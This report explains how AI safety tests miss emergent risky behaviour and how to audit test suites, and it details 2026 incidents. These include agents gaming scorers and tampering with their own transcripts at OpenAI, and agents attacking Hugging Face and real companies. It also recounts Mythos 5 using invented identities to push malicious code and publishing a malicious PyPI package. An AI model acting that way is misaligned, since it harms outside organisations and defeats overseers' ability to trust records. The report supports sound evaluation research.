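# Testing advanced AI systems for emergent risky behaviour: what current tests miss and how to design tests that detect it

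## What safety tests of AI systems measure, and what emergent risky behaviour is

Before releasing an advanced AI model, a company usually tests whether the model could do serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or deceiving the people who supervise it. Government institutes and private evaluators run similar tests. The company uses the test results to help decide whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards.

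Most safety tests of AI systems are designed to detect a danger that somebody has already thought of. Emergent risky behaviour is dangerous behaviour that nobody instructed or intended and that appears only under certain conditions, such as long working sessions, many copies of a model running side by side, or access to real computer systems. Tests can miss it by never creating those conditions, and their results then look the same as they would for a model without the behaviour. This is a practical concern because in 2026 several models did dangerous things during tests designed to check for something else.

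A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, it becomes an agent that can act over many steps. *Best Practice* (2026) describes an agent as a system that runs in a loop and determines for itself how to accomplish its task. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a joint network on testing methods run by nine countries and the European Union. Testers normally put an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should keep its actions from reaching real systems. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to stop. The transcript records what the agent wrote, reasoned and did during the run, including its commands and their output. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A test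 suite is all the benchmarks and other tests that a developer or evaluator applies to a model.

### Capability and propensity

Testing for catastrophic harm took shape in a May 2023 proposal, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. AI researchers already measured bias, toxicity, truthfulness and the recitation of copyrighted text, but the paper observed that very few tests aimed at harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It asked developers to test both what a model can do (its capability) and what it tends to do when it has a choice (its propensity). It named nine dangerous capabilities, among them hacking, deception, weapons acquisition and the ability to spread copies of itself. As a rule of thumb, it proposed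 treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful aims of its own.

The two kinds of test support different conclusions. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of the testing literature, give the example of a model that can write malicious code when told to but consistently does not do so otherwise. A test of its coding skill would not reveal that restraint. They also stress that one success proves a model has a capability, but repeated failures cannot prove it lacks one, since the testers may have asked in the wrong way. For example, Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly raised its performance.

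Propensity is harder to measure because it is a rate that depends on the situation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists common faults in propensity tests. Many reduce behaviour to a single score, which depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark. Many use hypothetical questions ("what would you do if...") with nothing at stake. Many also fail to separate propensity from capability. An agent that never tampers with a log file because it cannot find it gets the same perfect score as one that finds the file and leaves it alone, but a more capable version of the first agent might find the file and tamper with it.

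### Two senses of "emergent"

In machine learning, "emergent" most often describes an ability that small models lack and that appears as models grow. A developer who tests small models to predict the abilities of a planned larger one can therefore miss an ability that appears only at the larger size. Shevlane and colleagues list this among the limits of their proposal.

Emergent risky behaviour, the subject of this report, can appear when a model's circumstances change, even if the model itself does not. An agent may behave well through thousands of short sessions and then, thirty hours into a job, do something nobody asked for when its password has expired and somebody else's files are within reach. Shevlane and colleagues also warned that models may behave in unanticipated ways after release, as users find new applications or the model ends up working among other agents. They thought it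 impossible to anticipate all of this, so they wanted developers to keep monitoring and to build new tests from what they found. Grey and Segerie add that abilities which are manageable separately can be dangerous together. For example, a model that can both recognise a test and deceive might hide during testing what it would do afterwards.

Developers need to test every new model for abilities that appear as models get larger. To find behaviour that appears under certain conditions, they have to test the same model under more kinds of conditions and guess which ones matter. An agent that breaks into a computer because a tester told it to has only demonstrated a capability, but breaking in while trying to finish an unrelated job is emergent risky behaviour.

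### One test, from threat model to release decision

A hypothetical developer plans to release a coding agent that will work on a job for up to 48 hours. Up to 500 copies at a time will share a package server, which supplies the ready-made components that programs need. The developer expects 10,000 sessions a day. It tested the agent in 2,000 one-hour sessions, covering 100 scenarios with 20 variants each. One copy ran at a time, and no session produced a serious failure.

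Each of the 100 scenarios should be based on a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the system could cause a given harm. For example, an agent might be unable to finish a job because it lacks permission to change a package. It finds a colleague's password in a settings file, uses it, and publishes an altered package on the shared server, from which other copies of the agent install it. Grey and Segerie distinguish a full evaluation, which works backwards from such an account, from a benchmark, which tends to start from what is easy to measure. The weakness of working backwards is that people must write the account first, and Shevlane and colleagues warned that very capable models could find routes to harm that nobody had listed. Care in the later stages of testing cannot make up for a missing threat model.

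Next, the testers turn the account into a scenario with a code repository, an instruction to get the program working, a missing permission and a password left in a file. Then they write 20 variants. If these differ only in the programming language and the name of the file, they are close to one situation repeated 20 times. The scenario may also cover only half of the threat model. Testers who run a single copy for an hour can see whether the agent uses the password, but not what happens when 499 other copies install the package.

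The scenario also needs an environment, which here is a sandbox with an imitation package server. If the sandbox has no network, no neighbouring systems and no long wait, the conditions for risky behaviour may never arise. An artificial setting may also reveal to the model that it is being tested. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The sandbox can also fail to contain the model. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself might let those copies spread beyond the test.

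Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability during a test, by prompts, tools or further training. Testers who do too little of it underestimate the model. They can also overdo it by adjusting their prompts on the same items whose results they will report. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and advises testers to set aside 20 to 30 per cent of the items and not look at them until they have finished adjusting. To learn what the coding agent tends to do, testers should run it with the tools, settings and standing instructions that customers will have. If they want to know the worst it could do, they should use prompts, tools or further training to draw that out. They should not average the two sets of results, because they measure different things.

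Someone then has to decide which of the 2,000 transcripts contain a serious failure. With this many transcripts, developers often use a judge model, an AI model that grades them, and the International Network wants testers to compare its verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. The scoring rule can also be at fault. If runs are scored only on whether the program works at the end, a run in which the agent took the password and got the program working counts as a success. The Network gives clearer examples of models scoring well without solving the task, such as by removing a failing check or finding a solution file left in the environment.

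The developer uses the score to draw an inference about the world outside the test. For that inference to hold, the score must measure what it is supposed to measure, which is called construct validity, and the finding must carry over to real use. An average can also mislead when the concern is rare and severe, so the International Network suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk. Its guidance otherwise offers little help with the coding agent, because it leaves the interpretation of results, tests of propensity and most issues specific to testing agents to other documents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 announcement of draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

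The release decision comes last. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes it as a choice about whether, how and under what conditions to make a system available. Developers increasingly have to show that a system is safe enough, for example with a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, based on evidence, that it is. The danger at this point is that the people who approve the release will trust the tests too much. They may see only a score of zero and not know, as the test suite's builders do, what the tests leave out. Shevlane and colleagues feared this, and in an accompanying post, *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023), Shevlane wrote that model evaluation is "not a panacea".

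### Who acts on the results in 2026

The practice is now fairly formal among developers. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They acted without first proving the danger, which seems right when its absence is so hard to prove.

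Governments mostly test for capability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier, so five laboratories now give it access to models before release (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, which is a sensible way to find out what a model can do but reveals less about how the finished product will behave. An executive order of June 2026 added a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The government is to ask developers whose models cross the benchmark's threshold for up to 30 days of access before the first release to selected partners. The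 Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the same official both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

Outsiders can check little of this. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November the federal centre had a new name (CAISSI), no permanent leader and a budget about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press found in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). New York State has started its own testing programme, but it does not cover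 unreleased models (Engadget, *New York will independently test AI models*). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that evaluation results are valid and reproducible, the International Network notes.

For now, the company that wants to sell a coding agent is largely responsible for determining whether the agent will misuse a password without being told to.

### What the coding agent's developer can say

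Suppose a test runs one copy of an AI system at a time through 2,000 one-hour sessions, drawn from 100 scenarios, and its scoring finds no serious failure. This result is useful evidence, because the test would almost certainly have revealed a crude fault that appeared in one in ten sessions in situations like those tested.

But the whole suite contains only a fifth as many sessions as are expected on the first day. If 500 copies work for the full 48 hours, they will work 24,000 hours in total, twelve times as many as the suite contains. No tested agent worked for more than an hour, and no two copies interacted on the package server. To conclude from the clean result that the agent is safe to release, the developer would have to argue that its 100 scenarios include the ones that matter, that an agent working alone for an hour behaves much as it would over two days among other copies, that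 its judge would have noticed a failure, that the agent behaved as it would for a customer, and that 2,000 sessions are enough to draw conclusions about 10,000 a day. The developer may have good arguments for some of these claims, but it would need evidence beyond the absence of recorded failures.

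## Risky behaviour that appeared unplanned in test runs in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI agents had attacked real organisations or people during tests of hacking skill. The testers had told the agents to break into practice targets, but nobody had asked them to attack anyone outside the exercise. The testers could have learned almost nothing about these attacks from the scores alone.

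### OpenAI's runs on ExploitGym

ExploitGym is a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Each task names a target program and the one weakness that the agent may use. To prove success, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of arbitrary data that the target protects. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in parallel, many for several days. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they fetched software components from the same internal package server, which did not keep its users' activity separate.

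*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and describes as highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. For these tests, OpenAI had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

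In an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's target programs, the named weakness cannot be exploited. The benchmark's developers included these tasks unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell whether a weakness is exploitable. Agents given these tasks had no legitimate way to succeed, and many started looking for a way to cheat. Some searched the package server and noticed traces of other agents there. One left a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

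The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the target. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag by the wrong route. Hundreds of agents spent the following days trying to defeat the check they expected. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and an agent could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flag.

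The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of that effort. Agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the scorer worked. After one agent gained a foothold on 11 July, hundreds stopped their other work to help, and about 700 took part in all. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. According to the model, 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in task solutions or other agents' records, and around 60 were motivated mainly by the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

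A table of ExploitGym results would not have shown any of this behaviour. ExploitGym records whether the agent submitted the right flag, so a forged flag would have counted as a successful attack and inflated the model's measured hacking ability. Many of the agents at the centre of the attack stopped abruptly on 12 July, probably before submitting anything.

Only the transcripts and messages showed what the agents had understood. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One justified itself by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a real person because it amounted to social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did, and the agents very rarely considered alerting a human. Some gave up their own chance of success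 to run an experiment that might help the others, occasionally after other agents had pressed them to. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed what the group could do.

The transcripts were not fully reliable. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records, again because of the check they imagined. About 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, at least 96 of them, contained passages in which the recorded action or its result differed from the real one. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the reasoning they read was always about fooling the automated scorer, never people. They could not rule out subtler changes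 that they had missed. The 7 per cent does not represent OpenAI's agents in general, because almost all the agents in the sample had found the message board. The finding is still serious for testers, because they depend on transcripts to catch what scores leave out.

OpenAI had also had a warning on 4 July, when traffic from the agents caused an outage. The agents had gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June and were already leaving one another messages. OpenAI investigated, paused a number of evaluations and moved to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the messages. It allowed experiments to restart on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were communicating again. The new agents still had impossible tasks and shared a server.

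Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact what they published, though they state that they disclosed any redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They had no access to the internal model that carried out most of the attack. To analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and could have misled the investigators without being detected. The agreed scope did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern or how training had produced it. One researcher suggested that training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases could explain why the agents followed each other's requests, but the investigators did not examine this.

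### The UK institute's cyber ranges

AISI had given its agents internet access, so they did not have to find a way out. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine exercise to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent works on a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs. The internet access was meant to let the agents download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most that the models could do. It gave the agents no specific instruction against exploiting the internet access or manipulating people.

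Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test. In the worst sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert.

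Scoring the agent only on whether it solved the range would not have revealed the false identities. AISI found out because its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network on the morning of 28 July. AISI had not built any real-time monitoring for the evaluation, so the alert came from its general security monitoring. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, there might have been no alert. Staff stopped every run within an hour, then used automated scanning and expert reading of the transcripts to find the other actions. AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

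Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. It follows that the actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about one in five), one of the 35 with Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models, so the overall rate of 8 per cent is not a good estimate for any of them. The nine Mythos 5 runs were also not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent, which left public messages offering to collaborate, as well as accounts and files that later agents found and used. A tester calculating how much a clean result proves cannot count runs that affect one another in this way as independent trials.

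Tasks that seemed impossible contributed to this behaviour too. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed, so misconfigured prompts do not fully explain it.

AISI stresses that it observed few events, under very specific conditions, and cannot yet say how likely they are elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world. Its technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), therefore describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations". On the day AISI published its findings, a second independent organisation reported more cases of OpenAI and Anthropic models trying to compromise outside systems (Axios, *Safety testers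 find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

### Anthropic's search through its own transcripts

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own past tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models breached three real organisations in six of these runs, the earliest in April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

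The runs were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. A misconfiguration gave Claude internet access, although the prompt stated that it had none. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it includes in its products, but the models still had their safety training.

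The score depends on whether the agent finds the flag. The most worrying run probably counted as a failure, because the session timed out while Mythos 5 was preparing another attack. Someone who kept only the scores might have taken that run as a sign of limited ability.

The three models behaved differently from one another once there were signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real but carried on. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

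Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The third model, an internal research model, broke into an unrelated company's systems but stopped when it identified the company as real.

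Anthropic had to revise two judgments it made in July. The first was that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The second, which it made cautiously because it was based on three isolated incidents, was that the newest model had behaved best.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach, from January 2026, by an early version of Opus 4.6. The July review had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they had missed a set from runs that also had internet access. A wider scan then covered 481 million transcripts. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is some evidence that such breaches are rare, though it depends on how well Claude can recognise misconduct by Claude models.

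Anthropic also replayed the original transcripts from chosen points while changing what the model saw. It first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each step without the preceding history. They judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic then strengthened the evidence that the target was real just before the model committed to the PyPI plan. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of these replays, up from about 11 per cent, but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when the output explicitly stated that the machine was live on the public internet. A reminder to stay within the named systems stopped it 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only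 40 per cent of the time when given three turns earlier.

The internal research model's restraint was largely luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. When Anthropic told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed with the attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

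Anthropic concluded from these experiments that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. It regretted making strong claims in July about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. This mistake is easy to make when reading a transcript, and automated monitors can make it too. A new monitor that Anthropic tried, which reads the models' written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated.

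Anthropic's pre-release audits did not predict misconduct this severe. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 roughly 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to infer from the 30 per cent how they would act on real systems. The replays also reproduced the original environment imperfectly and relied on AI graders whose verdicts staff could not fully check. Anthropic has not yet studied the January breach in the same depth, and METR has agreed to investigate all four breaches independently.

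### Isolation failures or evidence about the models?

The incidents can be read as mainly failures of ordinary precautions. That was roughly Anthropic's view in July, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also points to gaps in how testers monitor and contain agents. The gaps varied. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, while *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's accidental internet connection with AISI's deliberate one. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. AISI is keeping some internet access but building finer controls into its ranges, to preserve the realism it thinks these tests need.

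Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task, yet over 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", a term that suggests granting a wish in a way nobody wanted.

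Poor isolation let the agents reach real victims, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five at AISI while five other models never did, since all seven models had the same open internet access. The numbers are small and the runs contaminated one another, but the difference is hard to attribute to the network. Poor isolation also does not explain why Mythos 5 proceeded about as often after Anthropic made the evidence of a real target much stronger. Testers should build a properly sealed sandbox, which would have protected Hugging Face. But the agents would still have responded to an impossible task in the same way, and a tester who looked only at the scores would not have known.

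The evidence does not support blaming the models alone either, because the internal research model that attacked strangers' systems gave up without attacking any when it had permission to give up.

### The conditions the cases share

The three cases have several conditions in common, though not all of them appear in every case.

| Condition | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apparent solution within the rules | An estimated 30–40 per cent of targets impossible | In some runs, because of a misconfigured prompt | In some runs, after the target proved unreachable or shut down |
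| A route to real systems | Through a vulnerability | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| Long runs | Several days for many agents | Unsanctioned activity spread over four days | About 10 to 34 hours of active work |
| Contact between agents | About 1,200 on a message board | Later agents reused what one had left behind | None |
| Product safeguards | Cyber classifiers off | Cyber classifiers off | Off |
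| Limits stated in the instructions | Use only the named weakness | No specific ban on exploiting internet access or manipulating people | None on where to search |

Clearer instructions would probably have helped at Anthropic and AISI, but OpenAI's agents had an explicit rule and put enormous effort into getting round it. Contact between agents allowed the Hugging Face attack to reach the scale it did, but each of Anthropic's breaches involved an agent working alone. Anthropic and AISI also lacked monitoring that could have stopped a run in progress.

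These conditions matter more than the number of runs. Anthropic's first review found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a suite of 2,000 runs would most likely contain no breaches. At AISI, 43 runs with Mythos 5 produced nine.

All three tests told the agents to attack something, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where Claude has no such instruction. This should reassure the developer of the hypothetical coding agent, whose customers will ask it to fix programs. But customers will also give the agent jobs it cannot finish with the permissions it has, and its long sessions on a shared package server will resemble OpenAI's runs more than they resemble the developer's own tests.

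## Listing the risk scenarios that a test suite leaves out

In a coverage audit, testers compare the situations in which a system will be used with those in which they have tested it. They can do this without running the model. Such an audit might have shown Anthropic that its pre-release tests included nothing like the exercises in which its models breached real organisations.

To audit a test suite, testers first list the threat models, then the conditions under which customers will use the system: how long a run lasts, how many copies work at once, which tools the copies have, what they carry over from earlier work and whether their actions reach real systems. They draw a table with a row for each threat model and a column for each condition, and write in each cell which tests, if any, put the system in that situation.

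Each cell should show how thoroughly the suite tests a risk, because a tick could mean that a scenario only touches it. For example, any scenario with a colleague's password in a file touches the risk that the coding agent will use the password. To test that risk in depth, the developer needs several scenarios that differ in more than their wording. The scenarios must give the agent a reason to use the password and enough time to do so, and the scoring rule must count the misuse even if the finished program works. If any of these conditions is not met, the developer should mark the cell "touched".

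### Known risks with fixed triggers

A developer who fills the table with published benchmarks will mostly get tests of familiar risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they have evidence of how it comes about. Of these, 170 (81 per cent) test known risks with fixed triggers, such as a set list of prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

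Another 33 benchmarks test for new forms of a risk that researchers expect but do not yet understand well, for example by having software generate many variations of an attack. Five benchmarks test for problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers have neglected, such as models performing worse on data unlike their training data. Only two benchmarks use methods that have turned up risks nobody foresaw.

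Fixed tests let a developer check that a new model has not become worse on an old risk, and compare models on equal terms, so the figure of 81 per cent is not a fault in itself. Problems arise when a suite contains only fixed tests. The review covers published benchmarks, not the private tests of AI companies, so it describes what a tester can find ready-made.

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34 per cent) include a statement of which risks they leave out. Yu and colleagues want builders to list the risks each benchmark covers and excludes, and their assumptions about how people will use the model. The builders of a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) might state that it excludes manipulation spread over several messages. Such a list would take builders very little work. Without one, a developer who assembles a suite from published benchmarks has to work out the omissions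 by reading the tests.

### How far the counts can be trusted

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) is close to a coverage audit of the whole field. It examines 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. It includes only benchmarks that measure safety explicitly, give enough detail for others to repeat the evaluation, and test agents that can use tools, run code or act on an environment.

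The first author read each paper in full and coded the benchmark against ten categories of risk. A risk counted as primary if the benchmark's builders had set out to test it, and as secondary if some test cases touched on it incidentally. Three AI models then checked the coding and suggested no change to 99.1 per cent of entries. Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates the reliability, because the models were reviewing existing codes. The counts therefore rest largely on one person's judgement, and a difference of one or two benchmarks between categories means little.

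Five of the categories (deliberate misuse, malicious instructions hidden in data, misuse of tools, misaligned goals and privacy) are each a primary concern of four to six benchmarks. The benchmark counts for the other five can be misleading.

| Risk category | Benchmarks with this as a primary concern | What Li and colleagues found missing or scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents together | 9 | Failures that spread from agent to agent; realistic environments |
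| Memory | 7 | Loss of instructions in ordinary operation |
| Autonomy and control | 6 | Deception in realistic conditions of use |
| Environment and ecosystem | 3 | Harm to digital systems |
| Robustness | 0 | Consistency when the wording changes; errors that build up over many steps |

The coding agent's developer would find three benchmarks on "environment and ecosystem" risks, a category that includes attacks through the supply of software components. All three test AI systems that control simulated household robots, so none would help with a shared package server.

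The benchmarks also test a narrow range of conditions. Li and colleagues found that 34 of the 40 use isolated and mostly simplified environments, four run real software in a sealed container, and one uses live websites. In 26 of them, the agent has only a fixed set of tools. No benchmark systematically measures how safety changes over extended use.

Changing a single test condition can greatly change the result. In a 2026 benchmark by Hopman and colleagues, which the review describes, agents schemed in 59 per cent of cases, but the rate fell to 3 per cent when the testers removed one tool. A developer who had tested only the version without that tool would have seen almost no scheming and had no reason to suspect the higher rate. Testers should therefore not assume that an empty cell resembles its neighbour.

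The review also records where the pressure to misbehave comes from. In 17 of the 40 benchmarks, it comes from a user who asks for something harmful or from malicious material in the agent's surroundings. In nine, it comes from other agents. In eight, it comes from the task, for example a performance target that the agent can meet more easily by breaking a rule. Only six directly test the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown.

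Li and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks test outside pressure too much and the agent's own tendencies too little. The imbalance is real, but the figure of six out of 40 exaggerates it, because the eight benchmarks in which the task supplies the pressure don't need an attacker either. Those eight are also the closest match to the incidents of July 2026, when agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Even so, a developer can more easily find a test of whether the coding agent obeys a malicious file than a test of what it does when it is stuck.

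Even a test suite with good coverage would not show which model is safer. When the same review ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks, the resulting safety rankings were essentially unrelated.

### Safety instructions lost in a summary

One gap in the review concerns compaction, which happens routinely in long jobs. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. As an agent works, its commands, their output and its own notes fill the window. The software around the agent then uses a model to summarise the work so far, discards the full history and lets the agent continue from the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor and several other widely used coding tools that mostly work this way.

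The summary is meant to let the agent continue its job, but it may keep the goal and next steps while omitting an instruction such as "ask me before you publish anything". In February 2026 a user, Summer Yue, reported that an agent had started deleting emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting. Li and colleagues attribute the incident to compaction. They found no benchmark that tested for this kind of loss in a search that ended in March 2026, but at least two have appeared since.

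Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, built ConstraintRot, a benchmark of nine tasks. In each task, the agent receives a rule and works through several harmless requests until the software compacts the history. The agent then gets a request that it can fulfil only by breaking the rule. For example, a company assistant has a rule against emailing anyone outside the company, and a user later asks it to send a contract to an outside lawyer.

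None of the seven models broke a rule while the full history was in their context. After the history was compacted into a summary, they broke one in 30 per cent of runs. The rate varied from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. A panel of AI judges checked 81 of the summaries for the rule. Agents broke it in 40 per cent of the 63 runs where the summary had lost it and in none of the 18 where it remained.

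Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only six for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn in training to refuse requests that break general norms, so they do not depend on a written reminder. A developer who tested only those norms could easily miss the much larger effect on organisation-specific rules.

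Chen also had one model write the summary and another continue the work. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 per cent of runs when it used its own summaries but 53 per cent when it used DeepSeek's. There were only 15 runs in each group, but the gap is large enough to matter, so a tester who uses a different summarising model from the one in the product is testing a different system.

Chen deliberately set a tight limit on summary length, so the 30 per cent figure is not a forecast for real products. In a separate experiment, violations fell from 28 per cent with a 15-word limit to 7 per cent with a 300-word limit.

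Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used much longer histories in *Lost in Context Compaction*. In one experiment, they asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. They ran 100 sessions, each with about 100,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or part of a word). The agent never deleted emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted some without approval in 30 sessions. When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the number fell to 13, so restating a rule helps but doesn't reliably prevent violations.

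Their benchmark, ConPACT, measures how many such instructions the summaries keep. On average, they kept only 17 per cent of the instructions the researchers had inserted. Wang and colleagues also collected 126 instructions that people had written in real reports of software problems, along with records of coding agents working on those problems. No summarising method kept more than 28.6 per cent of these instructions.

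Many of the instructions in ConPACT concern style or method, not safety, and most of the summarising models were fairly small, so the averages may be too pessimistic for a leading commercial agent. The effect of length is more worrying for testers, because a short test can make an agent look better at following rules than it will be on a long job. In one scenario, about 90 per cent of the instructions survived summarisation with a 10,000-token history, and the share fell as the history grew.

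These two benchmarks only partly fill the gap, because their main experiments compact the history once. Software may compact it many times during a 48-hour job, each time summarising a history that already begins with a summary. Ordinary performance scores are also unlikely to expose the problem, because an agent can keep completing its tasks after it has lost the rules for how to do them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that, for two models with million-token context windows, starting compaction earlier or later made no meaningful difference to task performance.

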